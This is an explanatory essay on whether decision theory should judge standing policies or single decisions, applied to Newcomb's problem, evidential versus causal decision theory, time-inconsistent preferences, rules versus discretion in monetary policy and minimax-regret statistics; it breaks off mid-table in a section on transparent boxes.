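# Judging a Standing Policy or a Single Decision: The Dispute and Its Consequences for Newcomb's Problem

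## What is the difference between judging a policy and judging a decision?

Decision theorists study which choices are rational for an agent, given her beliefs and desires. They can assess a single decision at the moment she makes it, or they can assess her policy, the general rule by which she chooses. The two assessments usually agree, because a good rule picks out good decisions. They appear to conflict in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a person whose choice someone has already predicted. Philosophers have argued about the problem for more than fifty years.

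### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may keep the contents of the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or of both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined her and predicted her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted one-boxing and left it empty if he predicted two-boxing. His record is very good. The agent knows all this, and she knows that nothing can change the contents now.

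The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969. In his version both boxes were opaque, and he wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) points out that later writers added the clear box and the percentages for convenience.

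Suppose, then, that the predictor is right 99% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The expected payoffs are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An agent whose policy is to one-box can expect $979,000 more than one whose policy is to two-box. But when the one-boxer stands in front of the boxes, the money is either already in place or not.

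| | Opaque box holds the million | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box holds, so decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would tell her, even if no such adviser exists.

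People disagree about Newcomb's problem. Nozick went through the first 148 letters about it from readers of *Scientific American*, and Gardner published Nozick's response in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Eighty-nine letters favoured one-boxing, 37 favoured two-boxing, and the rest suggested cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible or inconsistent. More philosophers choose two boxes than one. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey in which 31.4% chose two boxes and 21.3% chose one. In a 2020 survey, the figures were 39.0% and 31.2%.

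### Acts, policies and dispositions

An *act* is an option open to the agent at one moment, such as taking both boxes now. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every situation she might face. Everitt and his co-authors define a policy as a function from the agent's history of acts and observations to her next act.

In the standard problem, the agent chooses in only one situation, facing a closed opaque box. Leaving aside policies that involve tossing a coin, she has two policies to compare, and each sounds just like the name of an act. The difference is easier to see in a variant where both boxes are transparent. She might see a million in the second box or see that it is empty, so a policy has to cover both situations, and there are four possible policies. One is to take both boxes if she sees the million and only the second box if she sees it empty. *When to Take One Box, When to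 Take Two* (Neal 2026) notes that the predictor cannot be right about someone who follows this policy. If he predicts that she will take both boxes, he leaves the second box empty and she takes only that one. If he predicts that she will take only the second box, he fills it and she takes both. This is a property of the whole policy, and no single act has it.

A *disposition* is a lasting tendency to choose in a certain way. It is a fact about the agent's psychology, whereas a policy is a rule that she may or may not follow. The predictor needs something he can examine, so he looks for her disposition or its causes. Whether it is rational to have a disposition is also a separate question from whether it is rational to perform an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a way to reconcile the two camps, which holds that a rational person prepares for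 Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing itself is irrational.

*Ex ante* means from a standpoint before the agent has made the relevant observations. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe this standpoint by asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to doing at some earlier time, before she found herself in the problem. The earlier time may be hypothetical. Someone who first hears of the game when she sees the boxes can still ask what she would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

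*Policy evaluation* ranks whole policies by what the agent could expect if each were in force, and requires her to do what the best policy assigns to her situation. *Act evaluation* ranks the acts available to her at one moment by her beliefs and aims at that moment.

Both standards answer well-formed questions. Comparing policies requires a list of them, the probability of each prediction given each policy, and the payoffs. The 99% problem includes all three, and the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Comparing acts requires a list of them, the agent's present probabilities, the payoffs, and a method for connecting acts to outcomes. Once one picks a method, this comparison is also fully specified.

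The answers are also compatible. One-boxing can be the more profitable policy even though this agent, today, would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. Nozick found that many correspondents missed this. They read the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor, and objected that the predictor would have foreseen it. But a committed two-boxer already believes she will probably leave with only $1,000. She still thinks taking both is best, because she believes leaving the $1,000 behind would gain her nothing. She and the one-boxer disagree about which comparison should settle her choice.

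### Two ways of computing what to expect

The method for connecting acts to outcomes is itself a matter of dispute, and an older one than the dispute about policies. Write *a* for an act, *s* for a state of the world, P for the agent's probabilities, and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the value to her of doing *a* in state *s*. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks options by the outcome to be expected given that the agent takes the option. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks them by what she can expect them to cause. In one line each:

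- EDT: V(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)
- CDT: U(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), where the states *s* are ones that *a* cannot causally affect

The sign Σₛ means "add up over all the states", and P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of the state given that the agent does *a*. The formulas differ only in that factor. Under EDT, but not CDT, the act counts as evidence about what is in the box. CDT has several formulations, but according to the encyclopedia's survey, they give the same answer to Newcomb's problem.

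Under EDT, the probability that the box is full is 0.99 if the agent one-boxes and 0.01 if she two-boxes, so the formula reproduces the figures of $990,000 and $11,000. CDT uses her probability *p* that the box is full, which is the same whatever she does. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, which restates the dominance argument.

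EDT is not bound to respect dominance either, because whether one act dominates another depends on how the states are divided. Nozick's 1974 text rearranges the same four sums of money under the headings "he predicts your choice correctly" and "he predicts your choice incorrectly". If the prediction is correct, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is incorrect, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays nothing, so neither act dominates. The textbook chapter traces the dispute to this choice of states. Evidential and causal theorists agree that the states should be independent of the acts, but they require different kinds of independence. Evidential theorists require probabilistic independence, which holds for whether the predictor is right but not for the contents of the box. Causal theorists require causal independence, which does hold for the contents of the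 box.

Nozick defended the causal reading with a case about heredity. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency towards scholarship. T had neither the gene nor the tendency. The man slightly prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice of career cannot change who his father is. He also warned against relying too heavily on the comparison, because a clear case does not decide a difficult one unless somebody explains why the difficult one is less clear.

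How good must the predictor be before EDT favours one-boxing? Let R be his accuracy, equal for both kinds of chooser, and let value be proportional to money. One-boxing comes out ahead when

R × 1,000,000 > R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000.

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − R × 1,000,000. Bringing the terms in R together gives R × 2,000,000 > 1,001,000, so R > 0.5005. An accuracy just above 50.05% is enough because the uncertain prize is a thousand times the sure one. Neal calculates that the threshold rises to 55% if the uncertain prize is only ten times as large as the sure one. Many of the *Scientific American* correspondents worked out the 0.5005 threshold and saw no further difficulty. Nozick had presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor was right only 60% of the time. Neal, a two-boxer in realistic versions of the problem, thinks that Nozick misjudged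 people and that many would still take one box.

The R in this calculation has to be the agent's own probability that the predictor is right about her, given each choice, and this can differ from the predictor's public record. Neal discusses a story in which a predictor with a 99% record has asked a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes. Before deciding, she can infer that the opaque box is empty, so one-boxing would no longer be evidence of a million. Under both EDT and CDT, she should take both boxes. A proper Newcomb problem must therefore include the condition that nothing the agent knows about herself changes the predictor's accuracy, given her choice.

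### Four combinations

EDT and CDT are formulas, and each can be applied to either an act or a policy, which gives four combinations for the standard problem. It is easy to mistake policy evaluation for EDT and act evaluation for CDT, because EDT favours one-boxing and CDT favours two-boxing.

| What the agent ranks | Choice ranked best by EDT | Choice ranked best by CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, once she stands before the boxes | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
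| Policies, from an ex ante standpoint | One-boxing | One-boxing if her policy can still influence the prediction, two-boxing if it cannot |

CDT's ranking of policies depends on whether the prediction, or the evidence behind it, is already in place when the policy is judged. Cooper and colleagues therefore specify that they mean an EDT notion of the best policy when they write that the ex ante optimal policy is to one-box. In their example with a 75% accurate predictor, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing. Describing a policy as "in force from the start" has a similar effect, because it means supposing that the agent already had the policy when the predictor examined her, so that the prediction varies with the policy.

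The upper row of the table shows that a person can one-box without caring about policies at all. An evidential theorist considers only the act in front of her, and she takes just the opaque box because doing so is good evidence that it contains a million. She parts with policy evaluation if both boxes are transparent and she can see the million. Taking both then yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000, and her choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains, so EDT favours two-boxing. Yet with a 99% accurate predictor, the policy of taking one box whatever one sees still has an expected value of $990,000 ex ante, against $11,000 for always taking both. Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class reasoned evidentially. They argued instead that a commitment to one-boxing makes a full box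 likely, and after some discussion many of them agreed that this argument also applied to transparent boxes.

In Nozick's case about heredity, nobody predicts anything or rewards anyone for following a rule. EDT and CDT still disagree about which career a man should choose, at least on the simple reading Nozick gives, because his choice is evidence of something it does not cause. Their dispute can therefore arise without the dispute over judging policies or decisions.

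Everitt and colleagues looked for ways to extend EDT and CDT to agents who act many times in succession. They found two natural extensions of EDT and one of CDT. In one extension of EDT, the agent treats her next act as evidence about the world, and in the other she treats her whole future policy as evidence. The two coincide when only a single decision remains. Even the version that uses whole policies starts from what the agent has already observed, so it does not evaluate policies in the ex ante sense, which requires ranking them from an earlier standpoint.

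### A policy for a game that happens once

A policy can be judged even if it applies only once, as in Newcomb's problem, although the word "policy" suggests many occasions and long-run averages. One of Neal's conditions is that the agent cares only about the money from a single episode, so she has no motive to influence later predictions. He adds that this probably requires that nobody take part twice, which Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* stipulates.

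Repetition would change the problem. Suppose the agent plays every week and the predictor relies on her earlier choices. One-boxing this week costs her $1,000 but helps to cause a full box next week. CDT could then favour one-boxing for its effects, much as a shopkeeper who cares only about profit may give honest change to keep her customers. The two standards would agree in such a week, but we could infer nothing from that about the case where there is no next week.

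So when someone calls one-boxing the best policy to adopt always, "always" has to mean throughout the one game, both when the predictor examines the agent and when she chooses. The $990,000 is an expected value for that game because, supposing her policy is to one-box, she has a 99% chance of receiving a million dollars and a 1% chance of receiving nothing.

Policy evaluation compares one person's expected payoff under one policy with her expected payoff under another, letting the prediction vary with the policy. It is easy to misread this as a comparison of averages over different people. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to *Scientific American*, complained that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when they should compare the payoffs open to a given individual. Nozick replied in Gardner's column that the difficulty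 lies in deciding which probabilities apply to the individual. A two-boxer can accept every number in the policy comparison and still object that, by the time the agent reaches the boxes, she can no longer choose the policy she had when the predictor examined her.

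## When do the best policy and the best decision agree, and what makes them part?

The two-boxer's objection, that it is too late for her to choose a policy, rarely comes up outside puzzles. In most decisions, an agent who follows the best policy also makes the best decision each time she acts. This has a short proof, and the two standards can disagree when any of its assumptions fails.

### Why the two standards usually agree

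Suppose that an agent will make one of several possible observations *o* and then act. A policy *f* assigns an act *f*(*o*) to each observation. P(*o*) is the probability of the observation, P(*s* | *o*) is the probability of state *s* given that observation, and *u* measures value as before. The value of the policy is

V(*f*) = Σₒ P(*o*) × Σₛ P(*s* | *o*) × *u*(*f*(*o*), *s*).

The inner sum is the expected utility of the act *f*(*o*) for someone who has just observed *o*. The outer sum adds these expected utilities, each weighted by the probability of its observation. Changing the act that the policy assigns to one observation changes only that observation's term, so the agent maximizes the total by assigning to each observation the act with the highest expected utility given that observation. Act evaluation picks the same act once she has observed *o*. The only exception is an observation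 with probability zero, which adds nothing to the total, so a best policy can assign any act to it.

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a disease that 10% of her patients have. A test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. She values the outcome at 100 if the patient is healthy and untreated, 90 if healthy and treated, 80 if ill and treated, and 0 if ill and untreated.

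The probability of a positive result is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, and a third of the patients with positive results are ill. After a positive result, treatment has an expected value of 86.7, compared with 66.7 for no treatment. The probability of a negative result is 0.73, and 1 in 73 of those patients is ill. After a negative result, treatment has an expected value of 89.9, compared with 98.6 for no treatment. Multiplying each expected value by the probability of the corresponding result gives its contribution to the value of a policy.

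| Policy | Contribution from positive results | Contribution from negative results | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 23.4 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| Treat nobody | 18.0 | 72.0 | 90.0 |
| Treat only after a positive result | 23.4 | 72.0 | 95.4 |
| Treat only after a negative result | 18.0 | 65.6 | 83.6 |

The doctor can find the best policy by looking at one column at a time. Treating after a positive result contributes 23.4 instead of 18.0, whatever she does after a negative one.

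Her plan is *dynamically consistent*, meaning that the plan she judges best in advance is also the one she judges best at each step. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, the economists Lim and Park (2026) define the property using rules that assign an act to each possible set of data. A criterion for choosing among these rules is dynamically consistent if someone who has seen the data still finds it optimal to do what the best rule prescribes, again setting aside data with probability zero. By a standard result in statistics, expected utility has this property for an agent who updates a prior on the data.

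Lim and Park also require that the agent be able to combine policies. If two policies are available to her, then a policy that follows one of them after some observations and the other after the rest must also be available. Suppose a hospital makes the doctor commit to treating either all her patients or none. Then only the first two rows of the table are open to her, and the better policy is to treat nobody. But when a patient tests positive, she will want to treat that patient, because 86.7 is more than 66.7.

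### What the proof assumes

Apart from the freedom to combine policies, the proof relies on six assumptions.

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent's aims stay the same. | A person grows impatient when a reward comes near. |
| She ranks options by expected utility. | A statistician chooses the rule with the mildest worst case. |
| She updates by conditioning, so that her new probability for a state is her old probability for it given what she has observed. | Updateless theories rank policies by the prior even after the observation. |
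| She does not forget. | The absent-minded driver cannot tell which of two exits he has reached. |
| A best option exists. | In the puzzle of Satan's Apple, a woman decides on infinitely many slices one by one, and for every safe number of slices there is a larger one. |
| Her policy affects the result only through the act it assigns to what she has actually observed. | In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box depend on what the predictor expected her to do. |

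Newcomb's problem breaks the sixth assumption. In the formula for V(*f*), neither P(*o*) nor P(*s* | *o*) depends on *f*. But when the boxes are closed and the predictor is 99% accurate, the probability of a full box is 0.99 if the agent's policy is to take one box and 0.01 if it is to take both. When the boxes are transparent, P(*o*) depends on the policy too, since an agent whose policy is to take one box will probably see a million dollars. In other puzzles, the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after a different one. For example, a predictor might toss a coin and, after heads, pay the agent only if she would have handed him money after tails. The agent can no longer find her best policy by looking at one column at a time, because changing an entry in one column changes the figures in another.

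Forgetting and endless choices cause another kind of trouble. A forgetful agent may make the same observation twice in one problem, and her policy must assign the same act both times. An agent with endless choices may have no best policy, in which case telling her to follow the best policy gives her no guidance.

When an assumption fails, the best policy and the best decision can disagree, but they do not always. For example, Newcomb's problem breaks the sixth assumption, yet EDT recommends one-boxing both as a policy and as an act once the boxes are closed. The rest of this section covers three ways the two can disagree when nobody is predicting an individual's choice.

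### Aims that change with time

Suppose an agent values any reward she has to wait for at half its amount, no matter how long the wait is. On day 30 she will have to choose between $100 at once and $150 on day 31. On day 0, both rewards are in the future, so the $100 is worth 50 to her and the $150 is worth 75, and she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $150 is still worth 75, so she now prefers the $100, even though she has learned nothing new since day 0.

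The economist Robert Strotz gave the first analysis of this conflict in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He distinguished two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason stays the same as the date approaches. Or he may give the champagne less weight because it is a long way off, and that reason fades as the date approaches. If distance in time matters, every weight changes as the days pass, and his original plan remains the best one only if the weights stay in the same proportions.

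Strotz proved that this happens only when people discount the future at a constant rate, so that a reward *t* periods away has weight *k*ᵗ for some constant *k*. Moving the present forward by one period then multiplies the weight of every later date by 1/*k*, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Such a person gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1956 as in 1957. The agent who halves delayed rewards violates this condition. On day 0 she gives equal weight to a dollar on day 30 and a dollar on day 31, but on day 30 she gives the first twice the weight of the second.

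How should she deal with this? Decision theorists distinguish between three kinds of chooser:

- A *naive* chooser makes the plan that looks best now and expects to carry it out, but reconsiders at every step and follows her current preferences.
- A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will later prefer and picks the best plan among those she will actually carry out.
- A *resolute* chooser makes the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even when she would prefer, at the time, to do something else.

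Suppose that on day 0 the agent can also agree to give up her later choice in return for $120, payable on day 30. On day 0, this offer is worth 60 to her.

| Chooser | What she expects to do on day 30 if she refuses | Decision about the offer | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Wait for $150, worth 75 to her now | Refuses | $100 |
| Sophisticated | Take $100, worth 50 to her now | Accepts | $120 |
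| Resolute | Wait for $150, worth 75 to her now | Refuses | $150 |

The naive chooser refuses the $120 because she believes that she will wait for the $150, and on day 30 she takes the $100. Strotz called people who do not foresee such conflicts "spendthrifts", and he described two strategies for those who do. One is *precommitment*, in which a person removes her later options or attaches a penalty to them. Binding herself on day 0 to wait for the $150 would be worth up to $25 to our agent, the difference between 75 and 50. A naive chooser would pay nothing for this, since she sees no need for it. Strotz's examples include savings clubs with poor returns, and his decision to take his academic salary in twelve instalments when he could have taken it in nine and earned interest. He thought that people would precommit themselves more often if they were certain of their future tastes and opportunities.

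His other strategy, which he called *consistent planning*, is the one a sophisticated chooser follows. When there are finitely many steps, she can find her plan by working backwards. Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, describe the procedure for an agent deciding when to stop something. She first settles what she will do at the last date. For the date before, she compares stopping immediately with what will happen if she continues, and she repeats this until she reaches the present. A naive smoker, by contrast, plans each day to quit tomorrow. Jin and Yang point out that problems with infinitely many dates have no generally accepted version of the sophisticated solution, because the agent may have no last date to start from.

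Strotz held that it is irrational to keep following a plan just because it used to be the best one, and resolute choice was not one of his strategies. Later philosophers asked whether a rational agent can be resolute.

The question of whether to obey an earlier self with different aims has limited bearing on Newcomb's problem, because the agent there wants money just as much after the prediction as before it. The doctor's plan deserved her trust because she made it with the same aims that she had later, and had already allowed for each result she might see. The impatient agent's plan expresses her aims on day 0, and it is unclear why these should have authority over her aims on day 30. Strotz compared such a person to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, each with his own favourites, and doubted that one could say whose wishes should count.

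### Rules and discretion

A government's best policy can conflict with its best decision even if its aims never change. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with houses on a flood plain. Suppose society would be best off if nobody built there, but once people have built houses, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. If people know that the government decides each case on its merits, they will build, because they expect protection. If they knew that the government would never build the dams, no rational person would live there. Patents raise the same conflict. Once someone has invented a product, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expect this have less reason to invent.

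Kydland and Prescott proved the point for a government that acts in two periods. Let *g*₂ be its decision in the second period, *x*₁ and *x*₂ the public's decisions in the two periods, and S the welfare of society. If people can anticipate *g*₂, then *x*₁ depends on it. The full effect of a small change in *g*₂ on welfare is

(effect on S with *x*₁ held fixed) + (effect of *g*₂ on *x*₁) × (effect of *x*₁ on S, including its effect through *x*₂).

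When the government judges the policy in advance, it must count both parts. By the second period, the public has already chosen *x*₁, and a government that decides afresh will count only the first part. The two judgements agree if *g*₂ has no effect on *x*₁, or if *x*₁ makes no difference to welfare. Otherwise they generally differ, because the decision in the second period affects the result through *x*₁ as well as through what it can still cause. This breaks the sixth assumption of the proof.

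The problem in this argument arises even though the government considers every future consequence of what it does and everybody agrees about what counts as a good result. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising this was, since the problem arises even in a society of identical households. It does not depend on unusual discounting either. Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Stackelberg Stopping Games*, give an example with a sponsor who funds a project and a developer who works on it. The developer will stay only if he expects funding until the end. The sponsor's first choice is for both of them to stop halfway, her second is to finish the project, and her last is for it to end at once. At the start, her best plan is to promise funding until the end, because a plan to stop halfway would drive the developer away immediately. Halfway through, however,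 she does better by stopping.

The best-known application is to inflation. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected, so a government gains from surprising the public. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, developed this idea further. Write π for inflation and πᵉ for the inflation that the public expects. In a simple version of their model with convenient numbers, the government wants to minimise the loss

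L = ½π² − 2(π − πᵉ).

The first term is the harm from inflation, and the second is the benefit from surprise. Under *discretion*, the government chooses π after the public has formed its expectation. With πᵉ fixed, the loss changes at the rate π − 2 as inflation rises, so it is lowest at π = 2, whatever the public expects. People who understand this will expect inflation of 2, so there is no surprise and the loss is ½ × 4 = 2. If a rule holds inflation at zero and the public knows it, then π, πᵉ and the loss are all 0. If the public expects zero and the government breaks its word by choosing 2, the loss is 2 − 4 = −2, which is lower than under the rule.

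| | Public expects inflation of 0 | Public expects inflation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government chooses 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Government chooses 2 | −2 | 2 |

The entries are losses, so lower numbers are better. Choosing 2 reduces the loss by 2 in either column, just as taking both boxes adds $1,000 whether or not the opaque box is full. But when the public correctly predicts the government's choice, the government does better by choosing 0. The loss of −2 corresponds to the $1,001,000 that a two-boxer gets when the predictor wrongly expected one-boxing. A government can't reliably achieve that loss with a standing policy the public understands, because people would come to expect the surprise. Economists who estimate the effects of monetary policy face a similar limit. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, calculated the interest rates that would have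 suited the United States in 2006 and 2007 if each move had caught the public unprepared. The required surprises were so large and so close together that it was hard to believe people would keep being surprised.

### How far the likeness to Newcomb's problem goes

The philosopher Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, called rational expectations "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". Neither case requires a perfect forecast. Kydland and Prescott noted that their argument works even if the public predicts policy imperfectly. Suppose people foresee only a fraction *q* of the inflation that the government's policy produces, so that πᵉ = *q*π. A policy of zero inflation still has a loss of 0, and a policy of 2 has a loss of 4*q* − 2. Zero is the better policy when *q* is greater than one half, much as one-boxing becomes the better policy once the predictor is right slightly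 more than half the time. If the government can choose intermediate rates, its best policy is π = 2(1 − *q*), which is lower than 2 for any *q* above zero.

But a government can often adopt a rule before people form their expectations, for example by passing a law, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem usually arrives after the prediction. The law causes the public to expect low inflation, so CDT recommends passing it. Economists who argue for rules over discretion are therefore not asking governments to act against CDT. The government resembles the agent only if it has no binding rule and has to set inflation after expectations have formed.

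The public also makes its forecast differently from Newcomb's predictor, who examines one person and detects how she is disposed to choose. In the economic models, people work out what the government will do from its incentives, which the government also knows. This difference affects what EDT recommends. If people can tell whether this particular government tends to resist temptation, its choice of low inflation is evidence that they expected low inflation, and EDT may favour zero inflation. If they rely entirely on incentives the government already knows, its choice may provide no further evidence about what they expected. The government is then like the contestant in Neal's story, who could infer from the predictor's question that the box was empty.

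Governments also set monetary policy repeatedly. Barro and Gordon showed that a reputation for low inflation can partly replace a formal rule, since people who have been surprised once will expect higher inflation in future. In their example, inflation is a weighted average of the rates under discretion and under the ideal rule, and is closer to the former if the government discounts the future heavily. A government with a reputation to protect keeps inflation down because of what its choice will cause later, whereas Newcomb's agent plays only once and has no reputation to protect.

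### Criteria other than expected utility

The proof also needs the agent to rank policies by expected utility. Many statisticians prefer a criterion that does not require a prior, and a common choice is *minimax regret*. The regret of an act in a given state is the amount by which it falls short of the best act for that state. To evaluate a rule, one calculates its average regret over the data that each state might produce, and then looks at the state where this average is highest. The minimax-regret rule is the one whose highest average is lowest. In symbols, it minimises

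maxₛ Σₒ P(*o* | *s*) × *r*(*f*(*o*), *s*),

where *r* is the regret. The maximum stands outside the sum over observations. If one changes the act that the rule assigns to one observation, a different state may become the worst one, and this changes how much every other observation matters. The rule therefore cannot be built up by choosing the best act for each observation separately.

Lim and Park illustrate the consequences with an example from the economist Jörg Stoye. In a trial, 550 of 1,000 patients recovered on an old treatment, and 99 of 100 recovered on a new one. Almost anyone who saw these results would choose the new treatment, but the minimax-regret rule selects the old one.

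Stoye derived the rule for trials that assign each patient by a fair coin toss. It amounts to a vote among the patients. Each success with the new treatment and each failure with the old one is a vote for the new treatment, and all other results are votes for the old. The new treatment gets 99 + 450 = 549 votes, and the old one gets 1 + 550 = 551. This way of counting is sensible when the two groups are about equal in size, but here the old treatment gets most of its votes because its group is much larger.

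A statistician might choose such a rule in advance because it is designed to do well in the worst cases. If one treatment is much better than the other, a reasonable rule will almost always detect this, so the average regret is small. The worst cases are those in which the difference is small enough to mislead the statistician but large enough to matter. For a trial with 1,100 patients, Lim and Park calculate that the two success rates in these cases differ by about 2.3 percentage points. After the trial, the estimated difference is 44 points with a standard error of less than 2, so the worst case that the statistician was guarding against is no longer plausible.

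The example is extreme, since a fair coin would practically never put 1,000 patients in one group and 100 in the other. So Lim and Park looked for the conflict in data from a 2020 experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues with 500 Saudi men. Half of the men learned how many other men supported women working outside the home, which raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23.5% to 32%. Lim and Park divided the men into many overlapping subgroups and asked whether each subgroup should receive the information. Under the minimax-regret rule, 18 subgroups would not receive it even though the benefit was statistically significant in a conventional test, at the 5% level in 2 subgroups and only at the 10% level in the other 16.

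In one of these subgroups, 7 of 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of 16 uninformed men. The rule counts 7 + 15 = 22 votes for giving the information and 23 + 1 = 24 against. The evidence in such small groups is much weaker than in Stoye's example, and searching many subgroups will produce some significant results by chance. Still, the conflict can occur in real experiments.

Calling this a dynamic inconsistency is complicated, because testing whether a plan stays best requires a criterion for judging acts after the data are in, and minimax regret does not supply an obvious one. If the statistician starts with every possible prior and updates each on the data, she usually ends up with every possible set of probabilities again and has learned nothing. Lim and Park therefore describe a conflict between the minimax-regret rule and the way most researchers would read the results.

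They propose a criterion that avoids it. The researcher assigns probabilities to the data she might see, but not to the states. For each possible set of data, she finds the worst regret among the states that would remain plausible, such as those in a confidence interval. She then averages these regrets over the data. Because the maximum is now inside the sum, each observation has its own term again, and the agreement proof works. When choosing between two treatments, she picks the one with the higher observed success rate, at least when her confidence interval is symmetric around the estimate. But she has to assign probabilities to the data in advance, and she gives up the aim of minimizing regret in the worst of all states.

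When the rule chosen in advance conflicts with the judgement made afterwards, Lim and Park sometimes fault the rule and sometimes the judgement. The minimax-regret rule often recommends a new treatment on evidence too weak to pass a conventional significance test, and in those cases they think the test is too cautious. But when the rule rejects a treatment that worked for 99 out of 100 patients, they think the rule is wrong. In both cases they rely on a view about what the evidence supports, because the inconsistency alone does not show which of the two judgements is mistaken.

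## In Newcomb's problem, does the answer depend on the moment from which one judges?

CDT recommends that a government pass a law against inflation before people form their expectations. For the same reason, it recommends that an agent commit herself to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor examines her. If she gets the chance only after he has made his prediction, CDT recommends taking both boxes, although her goals and the rules of the game are the same. EDT's advice can also change, but it does so when the agent learns what is in the box.

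### Before the prediction, after it, and before birth

Suppose the agent has one chance to fix her later choice irrevocably, which philosophers call *binding* herself. The predictor is 99% accurate, both about people who bind themselves and about those who don't.

If she can bind herself before the prediction, her decision influences what the predictor finds when he examines her. Binding herself to one-box will probably cause him to fill the box, so its expected value is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for binding herself to two-box. CDT and EDT both recommend that she bind herself to one-box. A causal theorist who knows she would otherwise take both boxes should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to do so.

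If the agent gets the chance to bind herself after the prediction, CDT recommends two-boxing, because binding herself to one-box can no longer affect what is in the boxes and would cost her $1,000. CDT's advice changes even if she slept through the prediction and has learned nothing except that it is over. EDT still recommends one-boxing, because if she binds herself to one-box, that is evidence that the predictor foresaw it.

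Everitt and colleagues calculate what such a commitment is worth in an example where the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract before the prediction. The contract makes her pay a further $2,000 if she takes both boxes, and the predictor responds to it by filling the box. An evidential agent refuses to sign, because she would take one box anyway and expects $990,000 without the contract. A causal agent signs and then takes one box, for a total of $700,000. Without the contract she would take both boxes and expect $501,000, assuming an even chance that the box is full. But an agent who knows she is a two-boxer should expect only $11,000 without the contract, so she would gain by signing at any price below $989,000.

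Now suppose that the predictor made his prediction before the agent was born, perhaps by studying her parents, so she has never been able to influence it. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, uses this case to show that binding does not always help a causal decision theorist. Even if she can bind herself at any time in her life, she will take both boxes and probably leave with $1,000. An evidential decision theorist will take one box, because her choice is evidence about the prediction however long ago the predictor made it.

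We can still ask which policy would have been best before the prediction. Suppose a parent wants her child to be rich and can shape the child's character before the predictor studies the family. Under CDT, the parent should raise a one-boxer, but the grown child should take both boxes because she can no longer affect the prediction. CDT supports one-boxing in this case only if we evaluate the child's policy from a time before she existed.

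### When the boxes are transparent

EDT gives the same answer at all three moments because the agent doesn't learn what is in the box before she chooses. Its answer changes if she does learn this. The version with transparent boxes goes back to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), and Meacham gives a simplified version. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if he predicts that the agent will take only that box. She sees the contents of both boxes before she chooses.

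The four possible policies correspond to four dispositions that the predictor might find:

| Disposition | Predictions that would come true | Result if the prediction is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever she sees | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes whatever she sees | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
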